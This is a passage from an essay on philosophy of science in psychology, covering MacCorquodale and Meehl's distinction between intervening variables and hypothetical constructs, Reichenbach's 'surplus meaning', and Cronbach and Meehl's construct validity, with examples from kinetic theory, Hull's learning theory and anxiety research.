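The kinetic theory therefore fails the condition about truth that intervening variables must meet. If PV = K is false, something in the theory must be false too, but the law can be true while the theory is false. MacCorquodale and Meehl add that all scientific hypothesising argues this way, from true consequences to the hypothesis, and that the argument is logically invalid.

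The theory also fails the condition about words. No one reads m or v off a gauge, and a student cannot use the statement "mv²/2 does not change" until told that v is the speed of a particle and m its mass. The equation itself is therefore of no use without the claim that particles exist. For this reason, MacCorquodale and Meehl reject the view that equations always give intervening variables and that only the words around them make a construct hypothetical.

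In other cases, the words used to explain a term do make it a hypothetical construct. Hull measured inhibition, an animal's tendency not to respond, in "pavs", each of which cancels one unit of the tendency to respond. Defined this way, inhibition is an intervening variable. But Hull also wrote that inhibition fades with time because the blood carries an inhibitory substance away from the muscles, and a reader can reject that claim while accepting the arithmetic.

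The condition about grouping is harder to apply. Rearranging the kinetic equation gives v² = 3PV/Nm, where Nm is the total mass of the gas, which can be weighed. The root mean square speed v is therefore the square root of three times the pressure divided by the density. Nitrogen at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and atmospheric pressure has a density of about 1.14 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives a speed of about 517 metres a second. The calculation uses only pressure and density, so it looks like the exception that MacCorquodale and Meehl could not think of.

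The molecular speed is probably not an intervening variable, because MacCorquodale and Meehl's summary requires that the quantity be obtainable "without mediate inference". Anyone can calculate 517 from the pressure and density readings, but only someone who accepts the derivation has a reason to call it a speed. A physicist who did not believe in molecules could use the same number as a convenient combination of pressure and density, and for that physicist it would be an intervening variable. The condition about grouping seems to add little to the one about words.

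### What the particles add

The speed of 517 metres a second is faster than sound, and in 1858 the Dutch scientist C. H. D. Buys Ballot objected that if molecules moved that fast, a smell should cross a room almost at once. Rudolf Clausius, one of the founders of the theory, replied that molecules collide so often that each travels only a tiny distance in a straight line. Buys Ballot could object only because the speed was a claim about how molecules move, not just a combination of readings.

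James Clerk Maxwell used these collisions to work out the viscosity of a gas, its internal friction. When one layer of air slides over another, molecules keep wandering across. Those from the faster layer speed up the slower one, and those from the slower layer hold back the faster one. A molecule that has travelled further since its last collision comes from deeper in the other layer, so it brings a greater difference in speed. Roughly,

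viscosity = n·m·c·λ/3

where n is the number of molecules in a unit of volume, c is their average speed and λ is the average distance between collisions. If someone doubles the density of the gas, n doubles. But among twice as many others each molecule gets only half as far before it collides, so λ halves and the viscosity stays the same.

In 1860 Maxwell published the result that air's friction on a moving surface does not depend on the air's density. He called it startling and noted that the only experiment he knew of seemed to contradict it. Most people would expect thick air to slow the surface more than thin air. Maxwell tested the result himself, with help from his wife Katherine. They hung glass discs on a wire between fixed glass plates in a sealed chamber, set them twisting to and fro, and measured how quickly the motion died away. In 1866 he reported that the friction stayed the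 same from normal atmospheric pressure down to about a sixtieth of it.

Somebody who knew only PV = K would have had no reason to expect this. But the same experiments also conflicted with Maxwell's assumption that molecules were hard balls, which implies that viscosity rises with the square root of the absolute temperature. He found that it rose in proportion to the temperature itself. (Later measurements of air fall between the two.) Maxwell kept the molecules but now supposed that they repelled one another at a distance. "The kinetic theory" was several claims, and a successful prediction supports only the claims it depended on, so Maxwell's success with density gave him no assurance about temperature.

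As a wider warning, Wilson cites nineteenth-century theories of the ether, a medium that was supposed to fill space and carry light. These theories led to plenty of research and successful predictions, yet physicists now deny that the ether exists. Wilson adds that atomic theories were "extraordinarily unproductive" in the same period, though they were about something real. That claim is hard to reconcile with Maxwell's discs, but the ether is still a good reason not to treat one striking success as proof that a hypothetical construct names something real.

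### Hull's anticipatory goal response

A rat that reaches the food at the end of a maze chews, licks and salivates. Hull supposed that after some training, small parts of this behaviour begin to occur earlier, while the rat is still running. He called such a part the "fractional anticipatory goal response" and wrote it r_g. These movements would stimulate nerves in the rat's muscles, and the resulting impulses, s_g, would help direct it towards the food. Hull hoped to explain with movements and nerve impulses what Tolman described as the rat's expectation.

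MacCorquodale and Meehl class Hull's r_g as a hypothetical construct, although an experimenter could see it. They think the case for its objective reality is even stronger than the case for the electron's, because one can look for it with ordinary methods. Neal Miller, they mention, had already found some direct evidence of it without looking inside the animal. So a hypothetical construct can be observable in principle. Hull's r_g is hypothetical because, even if he had deduced from it every law connecting training with running, another explanation might still have been the true one.

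Suppose an experimenter numbed the rats' mouths and they still ran to the food as directly as before. The laws relating training to running would be unaffected, but the claim that small chewing movements guide the rat would be in doubt. But Hull had not specified which muscles and nerves were involved, so he could have answered that the response occurred elsewhere in the body. A construct that is observable in principle can be refuted only to the extent that the theorist specifies where it should be observed.

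Hull's own rule for theoretical terms, read strictly, would have excluded r_g. He wrote in 1943 that theorists can safely use an intervening variable when it is "securely anchored to observables on both sides". If he meant that every acceptable term must be anchored this way, and that anchoring makes it reducible to observed relations, then the rule excludes r_g and much of modern physics. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought the rule too strong for that reason, and called r_g, the anticipatory response, one of Hull's "extremely fruitful" hypotheses.

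### Whether the construct has to be true

A theorist can avoid the risk by treating such terms as useful fictions, saying that rats behave *as if* r_g occurred without saying whether it does. Maher and Gottesman (2005), in *Deconstructing, Reconstructing, Preserving Paul E Meehl's Legacy of Construct Validity*, describe how the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger influenced this idea.

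MacCorquodale and Meehl accept that a science can make progress in this way, but they think it is "the business of a hypothetical construct to be 'true'". In their view, Hull's papers on conditioning would be hard to defend as a convenient summary of the facts or as a help in managing rats. They remark that, apart from Guthrie's anecdotes, learning theory was not much use even to school teachers. They suspect that Hull wrote the papers because he thought the events in his diagrams may really have happened.

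In a footnote, they deny that this commits them to any "metaphysical realist thesis". They mean that a process in the animal objectively exists in the same sense that people have in mind when they talk about Singapore. Someone who has never been there believes in it because of maps, letters and other people's reports, but does not think that "Singapore" is a name for the maps. They leave it to philosophers to say what it ultimately means for Singapore to exist.

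MacCorquodale and Meehl's footnote is a little less neutral than they suggest. In it they avoid the argument over whether the whole world is somehow mental, but they also say that atoms are as real as stones and chairs. They follow Hans Reichenbach, who counted both molecules and other people's minds as "inferred things". Their view seems sensible, but an instrumentalist, who can believe in Singapore and still treat atoms as a device for calculation, would disagree.

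Theorists can also get into difficulty by switching between views of what a construct is. *On behaviorism, theories, and hypothetical constructs* argues that many behavioural theorists fail to distinguish realism, instrumentalism and pragmatism. For instance, someone might call a construct a mere tool when a critic asks for evidence that it exists, then name it as the cause of an animal's behaviour, which it can't be if it is only a tool.

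### The next lower level, and why libido fails

If a psychologist claims that something happens inside an animal, physiologists may find that it doesn't. MacCorquodale and Meehl expected the "pyramid of the sciences" to catch up with psychology some day, and thought theorists should prepare for it. An intervening variable only has to be convenient, but a hypothetical construct should also be compatible with general knowledge, especially with findings from the science one level below behaviour. That science is neurophysiology for a rat, and for an AI model it is the study of weights and activations, the numbers that the network stores and computes.

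This requirement is stricter than convenience but still fairly mild. Hull could posit r_g before any physiologist had found it, as long as he supposed only events that nerves and muscles could produce, and they can easily produce small movements of the jaw.

They argue that libido does not meet even this condition once the term means more than strivings. Suppose a man who has given up his sex life becomes anxious, and his analyst explains that his libido, having no outlet, has turned into anxiety. If "libido" means only the man's sexual strivings, the analyst has only repeated what was already known, that the man has unsatisfied desires and is anxious. The remark explains the anxiety only if something exists that builds up when blocked and can change into something else. Other explanations require libido to stick to objects, return to earlier channels, or supply the ego with energy.

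MacCorquodale and Meehl's first complaint is that the meaning of "libido" changes without notice, since the analysts brought in each property only when a case called for it. They do not object to libido being unobservable or hypothetical, and they think it naive to reject a theory for that. The unannounced change makes it hard to predict, for example, whether the man's anxiety should fall by the same amount if he finds a partial outlet. An engineer who knew how much water was behind a dam could answer the corresponding question, but the analyst compares libido to dammed water without saying whether libido comes in fixed amounts.

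Their second complaint is that the explanation needs things no one can seriously believe exist. The nervous system does not contain fluid-filled pipes or tubes, and they knew of no properties of nervous tissue that could correspond to the hydraulic properties of libido. An intervening variable can't be metaphorical because it is only shorthand, but a hypothetical construct can be, and if it has to remain a metaphor, it cannot explain what the theorist introduced it to explain.

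MacCorquodale and Meehl largely grant, at the end of their paper, the objection that neurophysiology in 1948 could not rule much out. They say that the pictures in a theorist's mind are irrelevant. A theory of libido needs only some brain process with the same formal properties as fluid in pipes, so that it builds up when blocked and comes out elsewhere. Electricians likewise talk about current flowing without expecting to find water in the wires. MacCorquodale and Meehl think that no neural process is likely to have the right combination of properties, but they call this a "best guess" and admit that such judgements are always uncertain while the lower science is incomplete.

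The guess can go wrong even when the lower-level science looks strong. In the late nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was only tens of millions of years old, which seemed too short for evolution as Darwin described it. A biologist who deferred to the physicists would have given up a true theory because of Kelvin's false assumptions about the earth's interior. A conflict with the level below is therefore a reason for doubt, but its strength depends on how well people understand that level.

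This concession weakens the second complaint about libido more than the first. Whatever physiologists discover, the analyst still hasn't said what libido does when a man finds a partial outlet. Until someone lists libido's properties, nobody can tell which neural process has them.

### Does the notion depend on what people can observe?

Psychologists often explain hypothetical constructs as terms for things that nobody can observe. One objection is that there is no real boundary between the observable and the unobservable, and that the idea of one is left over from the positivism of the Vienna Circle. If so, the notion of a hypothetical construct is unintelligible because it depends on that boundary, and psychologists should stop using it.

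In 1962, Grover Maxwell questioned the boundary between observing and inferring. People look at things through windows, spectacles, binoculars, and increasingly powerful microscopes, and he could find no point in this series where seeing stops and inferring begins. Bas van Fraassen later replied that a vague boundary can still separate clear cases, as the vague word "bald" still separates people with no hair from people with plenty.

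The objection weakens Wilson's scheme, which sorts hypothetical constructs by observability. The first group contains things that people could observe in some other field, such as a memory trace in the brain. The second contains things that are unobservable in principle, such as Freud's id. The third contains things that people cannot observe for technical reasons, such as an undiscovered planet or a black hole. Wilson would admit only the third group into psychology. In 2019 astronomers published an image of a black hole reconstructed from radio signals. People can argue about whether that counts as observing it, and Wilson's classification of black holes depends on the answer.

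The line between observable and unobservable matters much less to MacCorquodale and Meehl. They say that hypothetical constructs "need not be in principle unobservable", and r_g is their example. They ask whether the claim could be false even if the observed laws are true, which requires no general theory of observation. Two physicists who disagree about molecules both accept the reading on the pressure gauge, so they can agree that the readings leave the existence of molecules open. If a third physicist doubts the gauge, all three will have to find something else to agree on. The distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs then depends on what the parties to a dispute accept as observed, and a term can move from one category to the other when they accept more. That makes the distinction less tidy than the 1948 paper suggests, but still intelligible.

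*On the role of theory in behavior analysis* makes a different argument against the boundary: all constructs, including those behaviourists use, are inherently hypothetical because people rely on them to extend findings to new sets of variables. Suppose an experimenter calls food a "reinforcer" because rats press a lever more often when pressing brings food, and then expects the rats to pull a chain for it. The lever results don't guarantee that they will, so the experimenter must be relying either on a broader law, that what strengthens one response strengthens others, or on a belief about the rats, such as that they want the food.

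This is a good reason to ask people what supports their expectations about new cases, but it doesn't show that every term is hypothetical. The broader law about food is riskier than the law about levers, but it mentions only observable relations, and an experimenter can believe it without any view about what the rat wants. However, people who extend a term to new cases seldom say whether they are relying on a law of this kind or on a claim about something unobserved.

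Some of the confusion comes from the word "construct". According to *Rhetoric of psychological measurement theory and practice*, psychologists use it both for concepts and for the real but unobservable things that the concepts are about. The concept of libido exists, since people have written books about it, but libido itself may not. The question "Is libido a valid construct?" could be about either the concept or the thing.

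### Do inner causes stop people looking for outer ones?

Skinner's practical objection is that inner explanations distract people from outer causes, and it applies whether or not the inner causes can be observed. Leising gives related advice, that comparative psychologists should explain what an animal does by its history and not by concepts of mind that nobody could observe even in principle.

Simon and colleagues argue in detail against Palmer, a behaviour analyst who defends response strength as a hypothetical construct. Suppose someone hears in the morning that friends will meet at a restaurant at six. In Palmer's account, the news strengthens a "latent" response of going to the restaurant, and a look at the watch at a quarter to six strengthens it enough for the person to set off. Simon and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why the person looked at the watch at the right time.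 They would look for the answer in how people learn to check clocks and leave themselves reminders, which, unlike a latent response, a forgetful person can change.

They also borrow a comparison from another behaviourist, Howard Rachlin: trying to control behaviour by altering a brain wave is like reaching into a car's engine to pull a piston instead of using the steering wheel.

This is right for steering, but the engine matters when people want to predict what will happen under new conditions. A driver who has used a car only in summer may know its controls perfectly and still not know whether it will start at thirty below zero, while a mechanic who has tested the battery may have a good idea. Likewise, a man who suffers a concussion at noon may forget the dinner, even though he heard the same news that morning and has the same history of checking clocks. An account based only on the news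 and the history would not lead us to expect this.

The objection also fits some theorists better than others. Dickins and Rahman point out that the neobehaviourists, the generation of Hull and Tolman, derived their constructs from laboratory data rather than starting with a word such as "memory" and looking for something to measure. Simon and colleagues say that intervening variables and hypothetical constructs are not a problem in general, provided that people use them consistently, but they object to response strength because nobody can tell which of the two it is.

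A theoretical term may be like resistance, which one should look for only in an equation, or like Neptune, which one could look for in the sky. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off its expected path, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it. Both proposals made astronomers look harder, because Le Verrier had told them where to point their telescopes.

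*Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes a statistical model in which Killeen and Hall treated response strength as the common factor behind several measures. In the model, the overall rate of responding matched the supposed underlying strength perfectly. That result made strength look unnecessary, because a psychologist who knows the rate learns nothing more from the strength.

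Palmer proposes the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word, as a physical sign that the strength of a response has changed. But Simon and colleagues note that the size of this wave varies with how likely the word is in its context, so the wave Palmer expects could appear even if no latent response had grown stronger. To support his claim, Palmer would need a case in which a change in latent strength and a change in the word's likelihood should produce different waves.

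## What surplus meaning is

Palmer's latent responses, Hull's chewing movements and the particles of a gas all add something to the observed relations. MacCorquodale and Meehl called this addition "surplus meaning", a phrase Reichenbach (1938) had used in *Experience and Prediction*. People have used the phrase for at least four different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

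### Four kinds of surplus in "anxiety"

MacCorquodale and Meehl listed "anxiety" among their hypothetical constructs, as O. Hobart Mowrer, Neal Miller and others in the Yale group used the term. In an experiment Miller published in 1948, rats got electric shocks in a white compartment and escaped through a door into a black one. Miller then turned off the shocks and closed the door, so that a rat could leave the white compartment only by turning a small wheel. Many rats learned to turn it. When he changed the apparatus so that a bar opened the door instead of the wheel, they learned to press the bar.

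Suppose a psychologist multiplies the number of shocks a rat has had in the white compartment by their strength and calls the product the rat's "anxiety". The psychologist then finds that rats with more anxiety learn to turn the wheel sooner. "Anxiety" is an intervening variable when it is used this way, as a name for the product.

The psychologist might then add an existence claim. In Mowrer's theory, anxiety is a part of the reaction to pain that the animal has learned to make before any pain arrives, and the animal learns whatever ends this reaction. That could be false even if the figures for shocks and learning are right. If the reaction consists of things like a racing heart, an animal that cannot react this way should not learn. In 1955 Lyman Wynne and Richard Solomon reported disabling much of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and sweat glands, in dogs. These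 dogs had more difficulty learning to avoid shocks than normal dogs did, but they could still learn.

Someone can also expect a term to appear in further laws that nobody has tested. The psychologist may predict that rats with more anxiety will eat less in the white compartment. This could just be a guess that the effects of shock tend to occur together, which doesn't require any opinion about what happens inside the rat.

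Then there are the associations of the ordinary word. Most readers know what it is like to dread an exam, and they will probably imagine the rat dreading the white compartment, though the definition mentions only shocks. If the psychologist had written "quantity A", nobody would have imagined this. An association isn't yet a claim, because nobody has asserted it, but it easily turns into one. A reader who thinks of dread may expect a tranquilliser to make the rats slower to learn the wheel. That is worth testing, and it may be the best thing to be said for letting words keep their associations. (The Norwegian psychologist Ragnar Rommetveit published a defence of "surplus meanings" in psychological model-building in 1955.)

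In the remaining sense, surplus meaning is the logical gap by which MacCorquodale and Meehl recognised a hypothetical construct. The observed laws must hold for claims about the construct to be true, but they are not sufficient to make those claims true. An existence claim leaves this gap, but so does an untested law, since rats with more anxiety might learn the wheel faster and still eat just as much as the others. The gap therefore shows that a speaker has added something to the observed laws, but not what kind of claim they added.

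Writing A for the number of shocks times their strength, one can separate the four:

| What the psychologist asserts | Existence claim | Untested law | Logical gap | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats with more A learn the wheel faster | No | No | No | No |
| The same, but with "anxiety" in place of "A" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rats with more A will also eat less in the white compartment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
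| Something in the rat's brain corresponds to A, though nobody knows what it is or does | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A reflects a learned reaction to pain, and rats that cannot make it will not learn the wheel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The claim that there is an unknown something in the brain is an odd case, because it doesn't imply that rats will turn wheels or do anything else. It could be true even if the observed laws were false. MacCorquodale and Meehl had richer claims in mind, such as the kinetic theory, from which physicists can derive the gas law.

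They could reply that a true relation between shocks and eating would itself be an empirical law, so "anxiety" would still summarise only laws. That is fair, but a term's classification would then depend on laws that nobody has yet established. Meanwhile, the psychologist is relying on something that the tested laws don't support. So is anyone who expects an AI model to handle legal contracts well because it "reasons" well in mathematics.

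### The temperature of the sun

Reichenbach was arguing against positivists and pragmatists who held that a statement about something nobody can observe directly means the same as the observations that support it. He took the statement that the interior of the sun has a temperature of forty million degrees. Physicists had reached this figure by measuring how the energy of sunlight is spread over the different colours, comparing the result with light from hot bodies on earth, and adding some fairly speculative calculations. (Physicists now put the figure at about fifteen million.)

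Reichenbach concluded that the statement has surplus meaning because it includes predictions. One can infer from it, for example, how hot an object would become at a certain distance from the sun. This doesn't follow from the finite list of instrument readings that the positivists took to be the statement's whole meaning, because future observations don't logically have to agree with past ones. Reichenbach replaced the positivists' equivalence between the statement and the readings with a "probability connection", in which each makes the other probable but neither guarantees the other.

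So in this argument surplus meaning consists of predictions that people hold with some probability. The problem is that nearly every useful statement then has surplus meaning. "This wire has a resistance of 6 ohms" implies readings that nobody has taken, so its meaning goes beyond the readings taken so far. Reichenbach makes the same point about calling a man egoistic. The facts behind the judgement may be quite certain, but the man may still do something next year that doesn't fit it.

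### Walls, furniture and atoms

Reichenbach needed a further distinction to separate atoms from summaries. Any statement about a brick wall can be restated as statements about the bricks and how they are arranged. He called the wall a "reducible complex" of the bricks. "The state is waging war" can likewise be restated as a long set of statements about soldiers shooting, people working in arms factories and so on. He called things like the state *abstracta*.

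Reichenbach thought that whether abstracta exist was a question about how to use the word "exist". People usually say that the furniture in a house exists and that the height of a mountain doesn't, but nothing in the world would be different if they said the opposite. They only have to avoid counting a table, three chairs and a cupboard as five things and then adding the furniture as a sixth.

People infer atoms and radio waves, by contrast, from observable things. The inference is only probable, so no set of statements about the observable things is equivalent to a statement about the atoms. Reichenbach called these inferred things *illata*, from the Latin for "infer", and described them as "projective complexes" of the observable things. MacCorquodale and Meehl cited his contrast between abstracta and illata as the basis of their distinction between terms like "resistance" and terms like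 "electron".

### Birds outside the cube

To show that statements about illata have surplus meaning, Reichenbach imagined a world in which all of mankind lives inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. The cloth lets light through, but nobody can see through it. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A ghost has set up mirrors that cast a second shadow of each bird on a side wall. Repulsive forces keep people away from the walls, so nobody can make a hole and look out.

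At first, people see only dark spots moving about. Then someone with a telescope, whom Reichenbach calls the cube's Copernicus, notices that the spots come in pairs. If a spot on the ceiling has a short neck, so does one on the side wall. The two wag their tails at the same moment, and if one loses its tail in a fight, so does the other. Copernicus proposes that each pair comes from a single animal outside the cube.

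A positivist replies that "there are birds" is just another way of describing the pairs of spots. If he means that the spots match by chance, his theory and the bird theory predict different things inside the cube, and the shadows are evidence against his. Suppose the tails of two unconnected spots would wag together one time in ten, while the birds make a match practically certain. Three matches then favour the birds over chance by a thousand to one.

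But the positivist can improve his theory. He can say that a causal law couples the spots in each pair, so that whatever happens to one also happens to the other, with nothing outside. He now expects exactly the same shadows as Copernicus does. Reichenbach maintained that the theories still differ in meaning, because the shadows don't make them equally probable. His explanation, in a note for mathematicians, rests on Bayes's rule, which one can write as

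odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence given birds ÷ probability of the evidence given coupling)

Since both theories give the shadows the same probability, the fraction in brackets is 1. If the odds for the birds were 20 to 1 before the telescope, they are still 20 to 1 after any number of matching tails.

In the cube example, surplus meaning is a claim about what lies outside the cube, not a prediction that the inhabitants could check. That claim can have its own probability. This argument differs from the one about the sun, although he uses the phrase "surplus meaning" in both.

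The argument now depends on the figure of 20 to 1. Reichenbach's physicist reasons that wherever he has seen dark shapes change together like this, some third body was casting them. The inhabitants must therefore have seen ordinary shadows of hands and tables inside the cube. Otherwise, they would have much less reason to prefer birds to coupled spots. The positivist can also ask whether the inside of the cube is a good guide to the outside. The argument seems strong only where people have relevant experience of the kind of thing they are inferring. For a claim about a rat's inner state, that experience has to come largely from what physiologists know about nerves, which is one reason to take the next lower level seriously.

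Reichenbach used life insurance to explain why people should care about a difference they can never observe. The theory that the world will go on as usual until I die and then vanish agrees with the common view about everything I will ever experience. But people buy life insurance for their families, which makes sense only if the two theories differ and the common one is much more probable.

### What MacCorquodale and Meehl changed

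In the argument about the sun, Reichenbach compared a statement with the finite set of observations behind it. MacCorquodale and Meehl took induction for granted and compared a term with general laws. The resistance of a wire therefore has no surplus meaning by their standard, although it does by Reichenbach's.

MacCorquodale and Meehl also left out the probabilities. For Reichenbach, a claim's meaning depends partly on how probable the evidence makes it. The 1948 conditions cover only what follows logically from what, so a wild guess about the rat's brain and a well-supported one have surplus meaning in the same way. They dealt with the difference separately, by asking that hypothetical constructs be compatible with what is known at the next lower level.

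Near the end of their paper, MacCorquodale and Meehl wrote that hypothetical constructs have "a surplus meaning that is existential". Reichenbach had already insisted that the birds in his cube example have an existence of their own. MacCorquodale and Meehl kept that part of his account, which suited their aim of getting theorists to admit when they were making claims about an animal's insides. They dropped the part that his sun example illustrates, the surplus meaning in a prediction about untried conditions. As a result, they had no name for that surplus when the prediction makes no claim about anything hidden. It also matters to anyone who wants to know what an animal or a machine will do next.

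Reichenbach had applied his own version to psychology. Some behaviourists held that to call a man angry means that he speaks loudly, jumps up from his chair and slams the door. Reichenbach objected that this behaviour only makes anger probable. Someone who knew the man's exact internal state, including every process in his nervous system, could determine whether he was angry. For Reichenbach, then, "anger" ultimately stood for a physiological state, even though physiologists of his time could describe such states much less precisely than psychologists could.

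### Meaning from a place among laws

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave a rather different account from that of the 1948 paper. They wanted to explain how psychologists could justify saying that a test measures a quality that no single observation defines. They thought these qualities were "certainly not likely to be physiological", and mentioned traits such as latent hostility.

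In their invented example, students take a test, X, and a psychologist measures how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The two correlate at .50. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Reporting this figure alone requires no interpretation, but if the psychologist says that X measures "anxiety proneness", someone can object that it may measure academic ambition instead.

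She then collects more results:

- X correlates .45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers think they are.
- It correlates .55 with how much worse they think when they get painful shocks, and .68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire.
- Patients with anxiety states score highest on average, followed by people with reactive depression, then normal people, then psychopaths.
- X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which counts against ambition.

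Cronbach and Meehl would now be fairly confident in "anxiety proneness", provided that the current theory of anxiety accounts for the correlations she found and does not predict others that she didn't find. If the theory is so loose that it could have accounted for almost any pattern, the results don't support it much.

They called the system of laws in such a theory a "nomological network" (from the Greek *nomos*, law). Its laws connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, and constructs with each other. On this account, we say what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs. A construct has a place in science only if at least some of its laws involve something observable. People learn more about anxiety by adding laws to the network or making existing ones more definite.

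The network account offers an answer to a question that the defeat of the positivists left open. According to Rozeboom's *The Crisis in Philosophical Semantics*, the idea that theoretical terms must be equivalent to observational ones is dead, but what such terms do mean is as obscure as ever. A network gives "anxiety" a meaning without reducing it to sweaty palms or requiring a physiological account of it first.

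It also shows how a construct can support a prediction. Suppose a counsellor wants to know whether X will predict sweating after a failed *mathematics* exam. In the example, the sweating in the two subjects correlates at .60. But if all one knows is that X correlates .50 with the psychology sweating, which correlates .60 with the mathematics sweating, then the correlation between X and the mathematics sweating could be anything in the range

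.50 × .60 ± √((1 − .50²)(1 − .60²)) = .30 ± .69

The recorded figures allow a correlation between X and sweating in mathematics anywhere from about −.39 to .99, so X could even predict less sweating there. If both kinds of sweating are equally good signs of one proneness to anxiety, and X is related to them only through it, then X should correlate with the mathematics sweating at .50, as it does with the psychology sweating. The assumption turns a nearly useless range into a definite prediction, though it may be wrong. The surplus meaning that produces this prediction is a set of further laws, and the prediction is the same whether the proneness is a brain state, a habit or something else.

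Cronbach and Meehl say much the same about counsellors, who have to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody knows how well the test correlates with it. They think such forecasts rely on what people have learned about anxiety in general.

### Does the network dissolve the 1948 distinction?

Cronbach and Meehl don't settle this. They write that they lack the space to analyze fully how their paper relates to the 1948 distinction, and they warn readers against some interpretations of it.

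The network certainly keeps the logical gap, since its laws about anxiety don't follow from the observed correlations. It also makes untested laws more important than they were in 1948. Its effect on existence claims is less clear. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a way to state a theory without its theoretical terms. Applied to anxiety, it gives something like "There is some quantity that rises when people face failure, makes their palms sweat and disturbs their thinking." For this to be true, something must still exist, but it can be anything that fits the description. One theorist may believe that there is such a quantity and look for it in the brain. Another may use the same laws only to calculate, without believing in the quantity. Both will expect the same correlations between tests and behaviour, just as Copernicus and the positivist expected the same shadows.

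So the network doesn't abolish the distinction, but to apply it we have to ask what the theorist is claiming, because looking at a term and its laws is no longer enough.

The answer can also change as a network grows. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the notion of temperature began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. People then found that a column of mercury expands when things feel hotter, that observers agree better about the mercury than about the feeling, and that other relations, such as the melting points of samples of the same material, are more regular when measured with a thermometer. Eventually physicists explained the expansion by the motion of molecules. By then, touch, the original standard, was only a rather poor indicator of temperature. The term had gone from summarising sensations to being part of a theory about unobserved motion, with no obvious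 point at which it changed.

They say that intelligence testing developed in a similar way. Psychologists at first valued Binet's test because its results agreed with teachers' judgements, but now, if three teachers call a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists trust the test. This example is less convincing as it stands. People had good reason to trust thermometers over their hands, because thermometers made so many other relations more regular. Preferring the test to the teachers would require similar evidence, beyond the test's earlier agreement with teachers.

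Networks also make it hard to locate errors. Cronbach and Meehl admit that when two tests supposed to measure the same construct fail to correlate as expected, one can't tell whether the fault lies in either test or in the formulation of the construct. A theorist attached to the construct can therefore always blame a test.

### Confusing a concept with the thing it refers to

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and a few sentences later they say it has "associated meanings". But meanings of this sort belong to a word such as "cheerfulness", not to the attribute it names. MacCorquodale and Meehl had already been careless in the same way. They proposed "hypothetical construct" as a name for certain theoretical concepts, but in a footnote they wrote of "hypothetical constructs like the atom", and an atom is not a concept. They also asked that a hypothetical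 construct be "true", though strictly only claims can be true or false, not concepts or atoms.

Several later writers consider this a serious confusion. Michael Maraun and Stephanie Gabriel complained in 2013 that people who write about tests treat "construct", "concept", "factor", "latent variable" and "cause" as interchangeable. Nathalie Lovasz and Kathleen Slaney, who traced the history of the phrase "hypothetical construct", have also criticised psychologists for not distinguishing their concepts from what those concepts are about, as has Jana Uher more recently.

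This confusion can lead to mistakes. Suppose a committee changes the concept of "anxiety" to include worrying about other people, and adds five questions on this to a questionnaire. Average scores could rise the next year even if no one has become more anxious. A drug, on the other hand, might calm people without anybody changing the concept. A researcher who reports in both cases that "the construct has changed" hides whether the concept or people's anxiety changed. The same confusion makes it easy to treat agreement on a definition as evidence that the thing exists.

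One answer is that the confusion is mostly verbal. Most of the argument in the 1955 paper still holds if we write "attribute" where Cronbach and Meehl mean something that people have and "term" where they mean something with a definition. The students' sweating is then evidence about the students, and the network specifies how to use the word.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues went further in 2004 and proposed defining validity without constructs. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. This removes the ambiguity, but it also means that a psychologist can no longer defend a test of anxiety proneness just by pointing to a network of suitable correlations. If the students who sweat, the students who seem tense and the students who think badly under shock differ from the rest for three unrelated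 reasons, there is no single proneness for the test to measure.

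## Testing whether one underlying variable is enough

Psychologists who measure several signs of anxiety can check whether the signs are related in the way a single underlying quantity would require, without first deciding whether that quantity exists. The check also works for summary terms such as intervening variables. Tying an intervening variable to one measure carries little risk of error, but adding a second measure assumes that the two agree, which may be false.

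MacCorquodale and Meehl's silver and needle measures of electric current, for instance, agree only within limits. One ampere deposits about 1.118 milligrams of silver a second, so if the needle shows a steady 2 amperes for an hour, a plate in the same circuit gains about 8 grams. But some meters work by heating a wire, and these can also show 2 amperes for mains current, which reverses about a hundred times a second. The plate then gains almost nothing, because each reversal removes the silver that has just settled. One number is enough for steady currents, but an engineer who deals with both kinds needs two, the average current for the silver and the effective current for the heat.

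Hull took a bigger risk of this kind with "reaction potential", the last in his chain of terms between conditions and behaviour. He made three measures depend on it: how quickly an animal responds (latency), how likely it is to respond, and how long it keeps responding after the rewards stop (resistance to extinction). MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that these must correlate perfectly, apart from errors of measurement. Hull let reaction potential fluctuate from moment to moment, which could weaken the correlations, but averaging the latency over many trials cancels out the fluctuation. The relation needn't be a straight line, so training that halves the latency might lengthen the persistence by only a tenth. But if one group of rats responds faster on average than another, it must also be more likely to respond and persist for longer.

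MacCorquodale and Meehl left it to future experiments to test whether the facts would support Hull, but there was already some reason for doubt. Lloyd Humphreys had reported in 1939 that people who got a puff of air in the eye after only half of the signals learned to blink at the signal about as often as people who got the puff every time. But they were more resistant to extinction, meaning that they took longer to stop blinking once the puffs ended. A follower of Hull could reply that the end of the puffs was a more noticeable change for people who had always had them, so their reaction potential fell faster. That may well be true, but then persistence is a poor measure of the reaction potential that training had produced.

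Reaction potential can still be an intervening variable in the strict sense, because the claim that these three measures rise together refers only to observed quantities. But it is a much riskier one than a name for a single measure, because the measures might not rise together.

### Six links or nine

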